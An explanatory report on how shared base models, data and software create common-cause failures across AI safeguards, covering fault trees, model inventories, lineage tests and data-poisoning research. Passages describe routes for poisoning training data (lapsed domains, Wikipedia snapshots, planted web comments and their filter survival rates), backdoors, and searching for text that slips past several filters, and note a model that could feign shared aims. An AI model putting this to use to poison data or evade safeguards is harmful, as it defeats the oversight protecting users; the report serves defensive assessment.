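# Shared data, base models and software as common causes of failure in AI systems

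## Common-cause failure and the parts an AI system is built from

A common-cause failure is the failure of two or more components, at once or within a short time, because of one shared cause. The subject comes from reliability engineering, and the nuclear industry did much of the early work on it. In their university lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen date the first guideline on modelling such failures to a 1975 reactor safety study. Engineers worried about these failures because they undermine redundancy. A backup is there so that a plant survives the loss of the original component, but it gives little protection against a cause that disables both.

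Developers of AI systems now have a version of this problem. The company that runs an AI assistant usually adds safeguards to stop or catch harmful behaviour, such as a filter on what users type, a classifier on what the assistant writes, or a checker on the actions it proposes. Many of these safeguards are themselves AI models, and developers often make them from the same web text, openly published models and software as the assistant. One fault in those materials can affect several safeguards at once.

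### Fault trees and the assumption of independence

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an unwanted event back to the combinations of failures that produce it. The analyst writes the event at the top (for instance, "a user receives working instructions for a weapon"), asks what would have to go wrong for it to happen, asks the same about each answer, and stops at faults that need no further explanation. Gates connect the levels. Any one of the events under an OR gate is enough to cause the event above it, while the events under an AND gate must all occur. A power station with two diesel generators and a battery loses its on-site direct current only if all three fail, so the three failures sit under an AND gate. A tree contains only the faults that the analyst thought of and found credible, so a shared part that nobody noticed will be missing from it.

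Suppose that a harmful exchange has to get past an input filter and an output classifier, and that each of them misses 1 harmful exchange in 100. Both misses sit under an AND gate. An analyst who multiplies the two rates gets 1 in 10,000. But the general rule for two events is

P(both fail) = P(filter fails) × P(classifier fails, given that the filter has failed),

and the second factor equals the classifier's ordinary rate of 1 in 100 only if a miss by the filter carries no information about the classifier. This is what independence means, and simple multiplication takes it for granted.

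Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from one shared cause that always disables both. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor. The shared cause then produces a joint failure 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 of the time. The remaining failures, 0.009 for each safeguard, are still independent and coincide 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.000081 of the time. The total is about 0.00108, or 1 in 1,000, roughly eleven times the figure from multiplying the two failure rates. When the filter misses something, the classifier has about an 11% chance of missing it too.

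A third safeguard with the same weakness barely helps. If all three were fully independent, the joint failure rate would fall to 1 in a million, but it stays just above 1 in 1,000 because the shared cause makes all three fail together. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference presentation, makes the general point that no amount of redundancy can bring the total failure probability below the probability of the common cause, and that going beyond two or three identical units usually adds little. Jones also says that common-cause failures typically make up a tenth of all failures, but that figure describes conventional engineered systems. There is no particular reason to expect the same share among AI safeguards, and it could be much higher for two filters derived from the same model.

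### Root causes, coupling factors and dormant faults

Engineers have analysed common-cause failures for almost five decades, but Rausand and Lundteigen report that no definition is generally accepted. They quote a 2004 definition from the Nuclear Energy Agency, which describes a dependent failure in which two or more components are in a fault state simultaneously "or within a short time interval", as a direct result of a shared cause. The definition in IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, is narrower and covers only joint failures that bring down the whole system. The nuclear definition suits AI better. If two filters miss the same text for the same reason and a human reviewer catches it, the system has not failed, but its operator has learned that the filters are less independent than they seemed.

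Some definitions also exclude cascades, in which one component's failure causes another to fail. For example, an input filter might crash and its traffic then overload the backup filter. Spare capacity in the backup would prevent the second failure, but it would not help if both filters contained the same bug.

Rausand and Lundteigen split the shared cause into two elements. The root cause is the most basic cause of the failure, and correcting it would prevent this fault and similar ones. The coupling factor is the property that makes several components susceptible to that cause. If two pressure sensors read the same pipe through a single opening and solids plug it, the solids are the root cause and the shared opening is the coupling factor. Their list of coupling factors also includes the same design, software, maintenance staff, procedures and location.

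In an AI system, the root cause might be a bug in how a text-processing library handles a rare character, and the coupling factor might be that two filters both load that library. Fixing the bug helps both filters and would be worth doing even if there were only one. Moving one filter to another library leaves the bug in place but stops it from affecting both filters, and does the same for any undiscovered bugs in the original library. An assessor can usually look for coupling factors long before anyone knows of a root cause, by asking what two components have in common.

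Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, call a fault active when it causes an error and dormant otherwise. A fault that makes a software release crash on loading is active at once, so every service that installed the release stops and the operators know within minutes. A backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, can lie dormant for years in every model that carries it. Those models all pass their ordinary tests, and all can misbehave on the day someone sends the pattern. A long record without failures is therefore only weak evidence that two safeguards are independent, since a dormant fault in both would have left the same record.

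### How an assistant and its safeguards come from the same parts

The coupling factors arise in the process of building an assistant. The developer begins with a web corpus, a very large collection of text, mostly from public web pages. Crawling the web at this scale is expensive, so many developers start from the same public crawls and apply their own filters to remove duplicates and junk.

The next part is the tokenizer, the program that splits text into the units a language model reads. These units may be words, fragments of words or single characters, and the tokenizer gives each one a number. The model learns a separate set of values for each unit, so people who later adapt the model nearly always keep its tokenizer.

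In pretraining, the developer adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, until the model is good at predicting the next unit in the corpus. The result is a base model. Pretraining is usually by far the most expensive step. Few organisations can afford it, and many others start with a base model that one of those few has published.

Fine-tuning is further training on much smaller sets of examples and ratings. It turns a predictor of web text into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. Those refusals are a kind of safeguard, and they depend on the same weights as the rest of the model's behavior.

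The assistant relies on the remaining parts when people use it. An inference engine, often an open-source package that depends on dozens of others, loads the weights and computes the answers. A gateway holds the access keys and routes requests from applications to one or more models. Before the assistant answers, retrieval software searches a retrieval corpus, which may be a company's documents or an index of the web, and pastes the passages it finds into the model's input. Text can therefore affect an answer within hours of being published, although no training run or safety test included it.

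Now the operator wants an input filter. Building one from scratch would mean repeating the whole sequence, including pretraining. It is easier to fine-tune a published base model, perhaps the one behind the assistant, on examples that people have labelled harmful or harmless. The new filter then depends on the base model's tokenizer and web corpus, and the operator will probably run it on the existing engine and gateway.

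| Part | How a safeguard comes to share it | Accidental fault | Malicious fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web corpus | Its base model learned from the same crawl | Many sites copy one false claim | Someone plants pages to poison the training data |
| Tokenizer | It comes with the base model | A rare script breaks into useless fragments | Someone alters the published tokenizer file |
| Base model | Developers fine-tune both from the same weights | Poor grasp of a language in which users write | A backdoor in the published weights |
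| Fine-tuning data | One public set of harmful requests trains both | Wrong labels on a whole topic | Someone slips examples into the public set |
| Inference engine | One installation runs both models | A calculation error on certain hardware | An attacker tampers with a release |
| Gateway | Both receive their requests through it | A wrong timeout setting | An attacker steals the keys |
| Retrieval corpus | An action checker relies on the same documents | An out-of-date page | A page with instructions aimed at the model |

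Operators get almost everything in the left-hand column off the shelf. Avižienis and colleagues warn that such components may have known and unknown faults, and incomplete or wrong specifications.

### Accidental and malicious faults

Avižienis and colleagues call a fault malicious if someone introduces it to cause harm, whether during development or during use. All other human-made faults are non-malicious. These include plain mistakes and also deliberate decisions that turn out badly, usually trade-offs for performance or cost, so the label "accidental" fits some of them only loosely. For example, an engineer might make a filter ignore everything after the first few pages of a long document to keep response times down. If the output classifier has the same limit, both safeguards will miss problems that appear later in a long text, as a result of deliberate design choices.

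A miss rate of 1 in 100 is an average over some mix of requests. If the faults are accidental and the mix stays much the same, the average is a fair guide to future failures. But an attacker can search for a text that gets past both safeguards and send it repeatedly. The joint failure rate on that text is close to 1, whatever the average was. Shared parts make the search easier, because anyone can download a published base model and practise on it in private.

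### Failing open and failing closed

A broken safeguard can fail open, letting everything through, or fail closed, blocking everything. (The 1-in-100 figures above concern a different case, in which a filter runs normally but misjudges a single text.) Which of the two happens often depends on something outside the safeguard. When a filter crashes or takes too long, the software that called it either passes on the waiting request or rejects it, depending on a line of code or a setting in the gateway.

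Failing open and failing closed belong in different fault trees. A safeguard's crash contributes to the top event "harmful output reaches a user" only if the safeguard fails open, and to "the service is unavailable" if it fails closed. Suppose a faulty engine release stops the input filter and the output classifier together. If both fail open, the assistant keeps running without them, perhaps for days, because users see no change. If both fail closed, every request is rejected and users complain immediately.

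For that reason, failing closed is usually safer, but it can still do harm. Avižienis and colleagues reserve the term "fail-safe" for systems whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. If an assistant refuses everyone for an hour, it does little harm when its job is suggesting recipes, but much more when it helps to sort emergency calls. If many hospitals depend on the same filter, they all lose that help in the same hour.

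### Shared failure modes in alignment techniques

The same reasoning applies to the methods developers use to try to make a model safe in the first place. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) argue that layered protection helps only to the extent that the layers' failures are uncorrelated. They give the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail together is 1 in 10 billion if the failures are independent, but 1 in 10 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add no protection.

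They then examine which of seven general failure modes could defeat each of seven alignment techniques. Three techniques that developers can adopt easily share almost all of these failure modes. The three are reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers; a variant in which another AI model supplies the ratings; and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a less capable supervisor trains a more capable model. All three could fail, for example, if a model learned early in training to pretend to share its developers' aims. Dung and Mai attribute the overlap to the techniques' shared sequence of pretraining and fine-tuning, and to their shared assumption that judging an answer is easier than producing one. In the variant with AI ratings, the rating model and the model being trained may even start from the same weights.

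The paper argues from the literature, reports no experiments, and describes its argument as exploratory. When it says that two techniques share a failure mode, it means that the same condition could defeat both. It doesn't estimate how often they would fail together, so it provides no probability for an AND gate. The paper also excludes monitoring and other controls around a finished model, so it applies to filters and classifiers only by analogy.

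One of its conclusions still applies to them: a less reliable technique can be the better addition if its failures are less correlated with those of the others. In the earlier example, the filter and the classifier each missed 1 exchange in 100, and the shared cause left a joint miss rate of about 1 in 1,000. A classifier that missed 5 in 100, but for reasons unrelated to the filter's, would lower the joint rate to 1 in 2,000.

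## Listing what the systems and their safeguards share

To learn which faults could affect several safeguards at once, an assessor has to start by listing the components each safeguard depends on. Most of this work is clerical, but it is hard to find components that nobody thought to list and to trace models whose developers do not say which base model they used.

For example, a company might have an assistant that answers staff questions and can send emails and edit customer records. The assistant has three safeguards: an input filter, an output classifier, and an action checker that reviews each email or edit before it takes effect. A commercial provider hosts the assistant's model, while the company runs the safeguards on its own servers. One gateway routes requests to the model and all three safeguards.

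### Fixing the boundary and finding every model

The harm being assessed determines which components belong in the inventory. If the top event in the fault tree is "the assistant emails confidential records to an outsider", the inventory needs to include every component that could help cause or stop that email. That includes the retrieval software that found the records but not the company's payroll system.

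Components that are idle on a normal day are easy to leave out of the list. Gateways can often switch to a fallback model when the usual one is down. If the company has set the same fallback for the output classifier and the action checker, an outage would put both safeguards on one model, even if their usual models differ. Lists also often omit development tools. If the company used one large model to label the training examples for two of its safeguards, both may now have that model's blind spots, even though it handles no live requests.

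The next step is to list every model inside the boundary. Architecture diagrams tend to omit the smaller models, so it is safer to follow some real requests through the logs and write down each model that handles them. One request might pass through a language detector, an image filter and an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers so that retrieval software can find passages with similar meanings.

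Small models like these are among the most widely reused. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, and the most downloaded was a filter for explicit images. In July 2026 the most downloaded was an embedding model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, according to Friedman's *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. If the assistant and the action checker both search with that model, both searches may miss a document that it handles badly.

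### Recording the parts and building the table

For each model, the assessor records:

- the exact version, ideally with a hash of the weight file (a short code computed from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file);
- the parent model, that model's parent, and so on back to the base model;
- the fine-tuning data, and which people or models labelled it;
- the tokenizer;
- the inference engine and the packages it loads, with their versions;
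- the gateway, hosting company, retrieval corpus and any other service that the model needs while running.

Each entry also needs a date and a basis, which may be a supplier's statement, a test or somebody's guess.

The lineage has to go back further than one parent, because two filters can have different parents and still descend from the same base model. Laufer and colleagues found 146 derivatives of a single IBM model, granite-3.1, spread over five generations. In the example, the company made its input filter by fine-tuning an open base model, A. It bought the output classifier from a vendor, whose documentation lists the classifier's parent as a compressed copy uploaded by a hobbyist. The hobbyist had compressed an instruction-following model that another developer had made from A. The input filter and output classifier therefore both descend from A, while the action checker descends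 from B, a base model in an unrelated open family.

The assessor can now set the components against the systems:

| Component | Assistant | Input filter | Output classifier | Action checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model A | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| Base model B | Unknown | No | No | Yes |
| Tokenizer of A | Unknown | Yes | Yes | No |
| Public web crawl used for A | Unknown | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
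| Public set of harmful requests | Unknown | Yes | Unknown | No |
| Inference engine on the company's servers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Gateway | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Retrieval corpus and its embedding model | Yes | No | No | Yes |

Any row with a "yes" under two or more safeguards is a coupling factor that needs a closer look. All three safeguards depend on the gateway and the inference engine, so a failure in either could disable all three together. Listing only the models would have hidden these shared dependencies and made the action checker appear separate from the other two safeguards.

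An "unknown" should count as a "yes" until there is evidence against it. Otherwise the suppliers who disclose least would appear to have the most independent products.

The name of a model family is too broad for this table. Developers often release a family in several sizes, and each size may start from its own random weights but use the same tokenizer and much of the same training text. Two filters built on models of different sizes would then have separate rows for their base models but share a row for the tokenizer.

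### What the available documents record

Suppliers may already have some of this information in a bill of materials, a machine-readable list of a system's components. The two main formats are CycloneDX, from the security foundation OWASP, and SPDX, from the Linux Foundation. Both began as lists of software packages. CycloneDX has covered machine-learning models since version 1.5 (2023), and SPDX has had dedicated sections for AI models and datasets since version 3.0 (2024). A file in an older version can meet its format's requirements without listing any models, so the assessor should check the version number before drawing conclusions from a missing entry.

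CycloneDX and SPDX both let a supplier list a model and record its datasets and the models from which it descends. Nearly all of these fields are optional, and a valid file can contain false entries. Matching hashes show that two suppliers have installed the same file, but a fine-tuned or compressed copy of a model has a different hash from the original. In the example, hashes alone would not have linked the output classifier to A. A bill of materials also usually describes a product as it left the supplier, so it won't contain the fallback that the company later set in its gateway.

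The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training data. Under the template the European Commission issued in July 2025, providers name the large public datasets, describe licensed, user and machine-generated data in more general terms, and list the web domains from which they scraped the most content (the top 10% by volume, with a lighter rule for small firms). An assessor can compare two summaries to check whether two base models drew on the same public crawl. The summaries don't identify individual documents, so they can't show how much the two collections still overlapped after each developer filtered them. Providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025. The maker of a narrow safety filter may not have to publish anything, because the duty covers only general-purpose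 models.

For many open models, the main record is the model card, a description written by the uploader. About 67% of the models that Laufer and colleagues examined had one, with a median length of 238 words. Uploaders can also tag a model with its parent, but the tag is optional and Hugging Face has no way to verify it. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) analysed the site's complete download history from June 2020 to August 2025. The share of downloads going to models that disclosed their training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

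### How concentrated the supply is

Even without documents, an assessor has reason to suspect that two open models share an ancestor, because most derivatives come from a few families. The largest is Alibaba's Qwen. Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives on its site in an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research. That was 2.6 times the total for Meta and 4.7 times the number for Meta's Llama models alone. Google came second with 82,506. Developers added 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day during the first seven months of the year.

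These totals depend heavily on how "derivative" is defined. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 derivatives in the Qwen family, but more than 200,000 when it included every model with a Qwen tag. Alibaba's own figure is over 300,000 (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*).

The share of new derivatives is more useful for an inventory. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) puts Qwen's share at 69% in February 2026, up from 1% in January 2024. Two new derivatives picked at random from that February would both descend from Qwen about 48% of the time (0.69 × 0.69). These figures are limited because the count relies on uploaders' own tags and covers only derivatives of about 1,500 well-known models.

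Buying from suppliers in different countries may do little to avoid a shared base model. Most American releases with more than 100 billion weights build on Chinese models, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of the August report. Intermediaries can also hide a model's origin. The third-largest source of derivatives is Unsloth, a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-tune copies of other developers' models, so a filter whose model card lists Unsloth as its source may well be built on a Qwen model.

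Downloads are also concentrated. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of the site's 2.96 million model repositories, still about 44,000, account for 99.2% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues counted at most one download per user per day and found that 2,875 models made up 49.6% of the total. (The March report from Hugging Face attributes the same 49.6% to 200 models. This looks like a mistake, because the 2,875 models are the combined top 200 from each of 265 weeks.) Friedman took the 3,000 most downloaded models in July 2026 and found that the top ten accounted for 24.8% of that group's downloads and the top 100 for 53.4%.

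None of these figures measures how many live systems depend on a model. A company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, and Lambert and Brand note that cloud services may keep their own copies. The site's counts also miss models that people reach only through a commercial service. Automated software tests, on the other hand, inflate the counts by fetching the same files repeatedly. Longpre and colleagues give the example of vLLM, a popular inference engine whose tests keep downloading OPT-125M, a small model that hardly anyone uses. Many derivatives also have no real users; 85.6% of the models on the site have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads. The figures are therefore a good reason to check for a common ancestor, but they cannot determine the entry in any cell of the table.

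### Composer 2 and undeclared parents

In March 2026 Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, launched a coding model called Composer 2 without disclosing its base model. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reports that users then spotted references to Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and that Cursor confirmed the connection. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) instead credits Moonshot employees with the discovery. In a statement quoted by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described an authorised commercial partnership through Fireworks AI, a hosting company.

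Still, any customer who had drawn up an inventory at launch would have got it wrong. Suppose a firm had Composer 2 write its code and a second model, also derived from Kimi K2.5, review it. The firm would have seen two suppliers and two product names, although both models started from the same weights. Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the base. The extra training could well have changed which mistakes the two models share, but the base model still belongs in the inventory.

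The successor, Composer 2.5, also starts from Kimi K2.5, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains. Cursor has not disclosed the additional training data, so a customer can now fill in the row for the base model but not the row for data.

### Comparing the weights of two models

An assessor who has the weights of both models can check for shared ancestry directly, without relying on someone spotting a stray name. Developers start pretraining from random weights. Two models that started from separate random draws should not resemble each other unit by unit, whereas a derivative keeps traces of its parent's starting weights. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) turns this into a statistical test. The null hypothesis is that the two models started from independent random weights, and the p-value is the probability of a resemblance at least as strong as the observed one if that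 hypothesis is true.

In outline, the test works like this:

1. The assessor computes a similarity score for the two models, using either their weights or their activations, the intermediate values that each model computes while processing a text.
2. The assessor makes many altered copies of one model, each of which was as likely to come out of its training as the original. One way to do this is to renumber the units inside a layer and rearrange the connections to match. The copy gives exactly the same answers, and a random start favours no particular numbering.
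3. The assessor computes the same similarity score between each copy and the other model.
4. The rank of the original score among the others gives the p-value.

If the models are unrelated, the original numbering is no better than any other, and its score could fall anywhere in the ranking. If one model descends from the other, unit 57 in the child still resembles unit 57 in the parent. Renumbering removes that match, so the original scores well above the renumbered copies. With 99 copies, an original that scores higher than all of them has a p-value of 1 in 100.

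The researchers ran their tests on all 210 pairs of 21 open models and identified every pair that was not independent. The tests still worked when a developer had fine-tuned one of the models on a large amount of further text. An assessor who sets the threshold at 1 in 100 and tests 210 unrelated pairs should expect about two false alarms, so a large inventory needs a stricter threshold.

The exact p-values hold only under assumptions about the models' architecture and training. A supplier who wanted to hide a model's origin could rearrange its weights without changing its answers. For such cases, *Independence Tests for Language Models* offers another test, which starts by matching the two models' hidden activations. This test also works on models with different architectures and can identify which parts of two models have a common origin.

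"Independent" here means only that the models were trained from separate random starts. Two such models count as independent even if they learned from the same web crawl, or if one learned from the other's answers. A result of "independent" therefore supports a "no" in the row for base weights, but doesn't help fill in the row for web data.

The same approach does not show which of two related models came first. In *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) check a claim that one model is the parent of another. They subtract the child's weights from the parent's to isolate what fine-tuning changed, then test whether that change accounts for the difference in the two models' responses to probes. Their method also requires both models' weights, along with supporting evidence from the parent's owner.

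### Reconstructing a family tree without the weights

In *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026) try to recover a whole family tree of models, including which model came from which, without looking at any weights. Their method does need log-likelihoods, which are the logarithms of the probabilities a model assigns to each token of a fixed answer to a question the assessor supplies. Only some hosted services provide these numbers.

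Fine-tuning makes a model assign higher probabilities to the examples it trained on, and models derived from it later tend to keep some of that increase. So the assessor lists the tasks that developers may have used for fine-tuning, such as translation or summarising, and collects examples of each (the researchers used 100 per task). For each task, the assessor averages the log-likelihoods under a possible parent F and a possible child M, and subtracts F's average from M's. The result is the deviation for that task. If F really is the parent of M, M should do clearly better on one task, the one its developer added, and about the same on the rest. This leads to the score

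score(F → M) = largest deviation − max(second-largest deviation, size of the most negative deviation).

Suppose a developer fine-tuned a base model on maths and then fine-tuned the result on translation. Compared with the maths model, the final model might gain 0.8 on translation and 0.05 on maths, for a score of 0.75. Compared with the base model, it might gain 0.8 on translation and 0.6 on maths, for a score of 0.2. If the assessor instead treats the final model as the parent of the maths model, the translation deviation is −0.8 and the score is about the same. The method, TRACE-Edge, computes this score for every ordered pair of models and finds the tree with the highest total.

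The researchers tested it on 25 trees they had built, each with seven or nine models. They compared it with TRACE-Set, which estimates the set of tasks in each model's history and looks for a parent whose set is one task smaller, and with two simpler methods. All the methods started with the true base model. The table shows the share of parents each method identified correctly.

| Method | Access to the models | Using the actual training examples | Using similar examples |
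|---|---|---|---|
| Assume that every model comes straight from the base | None | 32% | 32% |
| Link the models whose outputs differ least | Outputs | 62% | 51% |
| TRACE-Set | Log-likelihoods | 84% | 50% |
| TRACE-Edge | Log-likelihoods | 74% | 56% |

The company in the example is unlikely to have its vendor's training examples, so the right-hand column is the relevant one. In that column, TRACE-Edge does only slightly better than the comparison of outputs. Its accuracy also varied a lot between types of tree. It was 23% for trees that started from Llama-3.1-8B, which is worse than assuming that every model came straight from the base. A simple comparison of the models' weights found every link in every tree, though not its direction, so an assessor who can get the weights should use them.

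The method also requires a full list of the fine-tuning tasks, assumes that no intermediate model is missing, and excludes merged models, which have several parents. It further assumes that all the models descend from one base model, which is often what an assessor wants to find out, so it is more useful once the common base is known. For example, the input filter and the output classifier both descend from A, but they may also share a later ancestor. The direction of descent matters because, as Ogawa and colleagues note, a parent's vulnerabilities can spread to its child but not the other way round.

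### When only the answers are available

Assessors cannot get the weights or log-likelihoods of many hosted models, so they have to work from the models' answers. Wrong answers are the most informative, because two good models will agree on most of the right ones anyway.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 3,100 of the questions (22%), and they gave the same wrong answer on all but about four of those (99.87%). The researchers knew of no publicly stated direct relationship between the two models. The average pair of models agreed on about 60% of the questions that both got wrong. Two Llama models, one of which appears to be an extension of the other that can also read images, agreed on 97%.

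An assessor cannot tell from the answers alone why the two models match. The models might have the same weights, one might have learned from the other's outputs, or a data collection error might have credited one model's answers to both. If two safeguards used these models, the assessor should still record them in the inventory as presumed to share a base model until the suppliers show otherwise.

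Lower rates of agreement are harder to interpret, because unrelated models also make many of the same mistakes. Ogawa and colleagues describe an earlier method by Nikolic and colleagues that accounts for this. It measures how often two models predict the same next unit of text and compares that rate with the rates for models known to be unrelated. A high rate is evidence of a link, but a low rate doesn't rule one out, because heavy fine-tuning can greatly change a model's answers. Ordinary questions also wouldn't reveal a backdoor that both models had inherited.

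In the example, the company can do little more to fill in the assistant's column than ask the provider in writing whether the hosted model descends from A or B, and compare the model's answers with those of A, B and several unrelated models. If the provider declines to answer, and the hosted model agrees with A no more often than the unrelated models do, the company leaves the entry for A at "unknown" and records the date and test result beside it.

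## Judging whether shared training data could spread a fault

In the example, the input filter and the output classifier descend from base model A and the action checker from B, and the company doesn't yet know whether B's developer used the same web crawl as A's. If so, one body of bad text could have given A and B the same fault, and all three safeguards might now share it. (A backdoor that someone put directly into A's published weights would reach only A's descendants.)

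Four conditions have to hold for this to happen. Both developers must collect the bad text, and enough of it must survive their filters and their removal of duplicates. Both models must then learn the fault and keep it through the later training that turns a base model into a safeguard. The probability of a shared fault is therefore

P(both collect the text) × P(both keep enough of it) × P(both models learn the fault) × P(both retain it),

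where each factor takes the earlier conditions as given. An assessor who worked out the chance for one model and squared it would be assuming independence again. Developers who use the same crawl and the same filtering software will probably let the same text through.

The bad text may be a mistake, or someone may have planted it to give the trained model a fault, which researchers call data poisoning. Most experiments are on poisoning, but one well-known accident seems to have met all four conditions.

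### An accidental error that reached AI models

Several scientific papers mention "vegetative electron microscopy", a technique that does not exist. According to Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real*, a Russian chemist first noticed the phrase in a 2022 journal paper, since retracted. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that the chemist told Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who looks for fraud in research, and that Magazinov found more papers that used the phrase. He suggested that it came from faulty digital processing of a two-column article published in 1959. "Vegetative" stood in the left column opposite "electron microscopy" in the right, so software that read straight across the page would have joined them.

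The phrase now appears in AI models' answers too. According to Gizmodo's *A Scanning Error Created a Fake Science Term*, the researchers who traced it call such an error a "digital fossil" and consider it nearly impossible to remove. One difficulty, according to ADM+S, an Australian research centre that studies automated decision-making, is that filtering out every page containing the phrase would also remove the articles that explain the mistake. Outsiders can't easily trace the error through the training data either, because OpenAI and many other developers won't describe that data precisely.

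It is much less clear how different models came to have the same error. They might have learned it from the scanned article, from later papers that repeated it, or from each other's output. An assistant that searches the web could also pick it up from a page while answering. Nobody outside the developers knows how many copies of the error were in each model's training data. This particular phrase does little harm, but the same kind of scanning error could join a drug's name to the wrong dose. If an assistant and the model that checks its answers had both learned that dose, the check would not catch the mistake.

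### Whether both developers collect the text

In 2023 it was still unclear whether an outsider could reliably get altered material into the datasets used to train large models. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) showed two ways to do it.

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions. Each developer downloads the images separately, perhaps years after someone compiled the list, and by then a website may have a new owner who could replace its images. "Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" calculates that control of 0.01% of the images in either of two large datasets, LAION-400M and COYO-700M, would have cost $60. The researchers also bought a few lapsed domain names and logged the requests. They counted more than 800 downloads, across ten datasets, that an attacker could have tampered with, but found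 no evidence that anyone had done so.

The other affects Wikipedia. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which keep any bad edit that was live when Wikipedia's software copied the page. Carlini and colleagues estimated that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in an English snapshot, though they expected editing limits and bans to keep the real figure lower. Of the 35 other language editions they examined, 22 were easier to alter than the English one, and multilingual datasets tend to rely more on Wikipedia. Safeguards for smaller languages may therefore be more exposed to this kind of tampering.

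The researchers reported their findings to the maintainers of all ten image datasets. Six now include a hash of each image, so that developers can discard any image that has changed, and the researchers added a hash-checking option to the most popular download tool. The check also rejects images that someone has merely resized. Of the 3.3 million images in one older dataset, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Three datasets released after the first version of the paper still had no hashes when the researchers updated it. The researchers also advised Wikipedia to copy its pages in random order, or to hold back each snapshot until editors had had time to remove vandalism.

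Neither remedy suits a general crawl of the web, which has no trusted original to compare against and no editors to review changes. The hashes don't help with accidental errors either, since they preserve any mistake already there when someone compiled the list.

How developers obtain a dataset also affects how likely their models are to share a fault. Two developers who download the same list of links in different months may get different images. A snapshot is the same file for everyone, so a bad edit in it reaches every developer who uses it. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, also comes in fixed releases. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) reports that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an open training collection, and all of those in two others, DCLM and FineWeb. It is therefore reasonable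 to presume that two open models from different developers were trained on much of the same text.

### Whether enough of it survives filtering

Graf and colleagues followed one kind of planted text, comments on public web pages, through the steps that turn a crawl into training data. They replaced existing comments with their own in saved pages from Common Crawl, rather than posting on real websites, and then ran the pages through the text extraction and filters used for Dolma 3.

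| Step | Share that passes |
|---|---|
| The page has a comment section | 3.4% |
| The comment survives the extraction of plain text | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, repetition and so on | 28.8% |
| The page passes the filter for English | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |
| All steps together | 0.13% |

Removing duplicate documents made no difference. The total is small, but so is Wikipedia's share of the documents in Dolma 3, at 0.067%. The researchers estimated that an attacker who wanted 250 planted documents in the final collection would have to try between 100,000 and 1 million pages, which they consider feasible with automated commenting. The other route they examined, advertisements, doesn't work because a standard crawl doesn't capture their text.

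The filters barely distinguished planted comments from ordinary ones. Once extracted, 5.5% of the planted comments passed all three filters, compared with 7.2% of the ordinary ones. The filters score the page as a whole, so good surrounding text helps a comment pass. Whether a fault survives depends more on its type. Some developers have a model rewrite web pages before training on them, and in the researchers' tests this removed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims. An accidental error is likely to survive rewriting because it looks like ordinary prose and often comes from a respectable source.

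These figures come from one set of filters, and B's developer may have used another. Even so, different filters may not stop both models from acquiring the same fault. Suppose that 10,000 pages containing the same planted comment reach both developers, and that each developer's filters independently keep 5.5% of them. Each collection would contain about 550 of these pages, but only about 30 would be in both (10,000 × 0.055 × 0.055). If 250 such pages are enough to cause a fault, both models could acquire it from almost entirely different pages. Different filters protect better against an error that exists in only a few places, since one developer may happen to drop every copy.

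### Whether the models learn it

In October 2025, a team from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested whether a larger training corpus dilutes poisoned data, making the largest models the hardest to affect. Researchers used to describe poisoned data as a share of the training data, which implies that it does. The experiments were the largest of their kind at the time.

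For *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion weights. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per weight, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, which made eight combinations of model and corpus. They ran each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data, using three random seeds for each number of documents.

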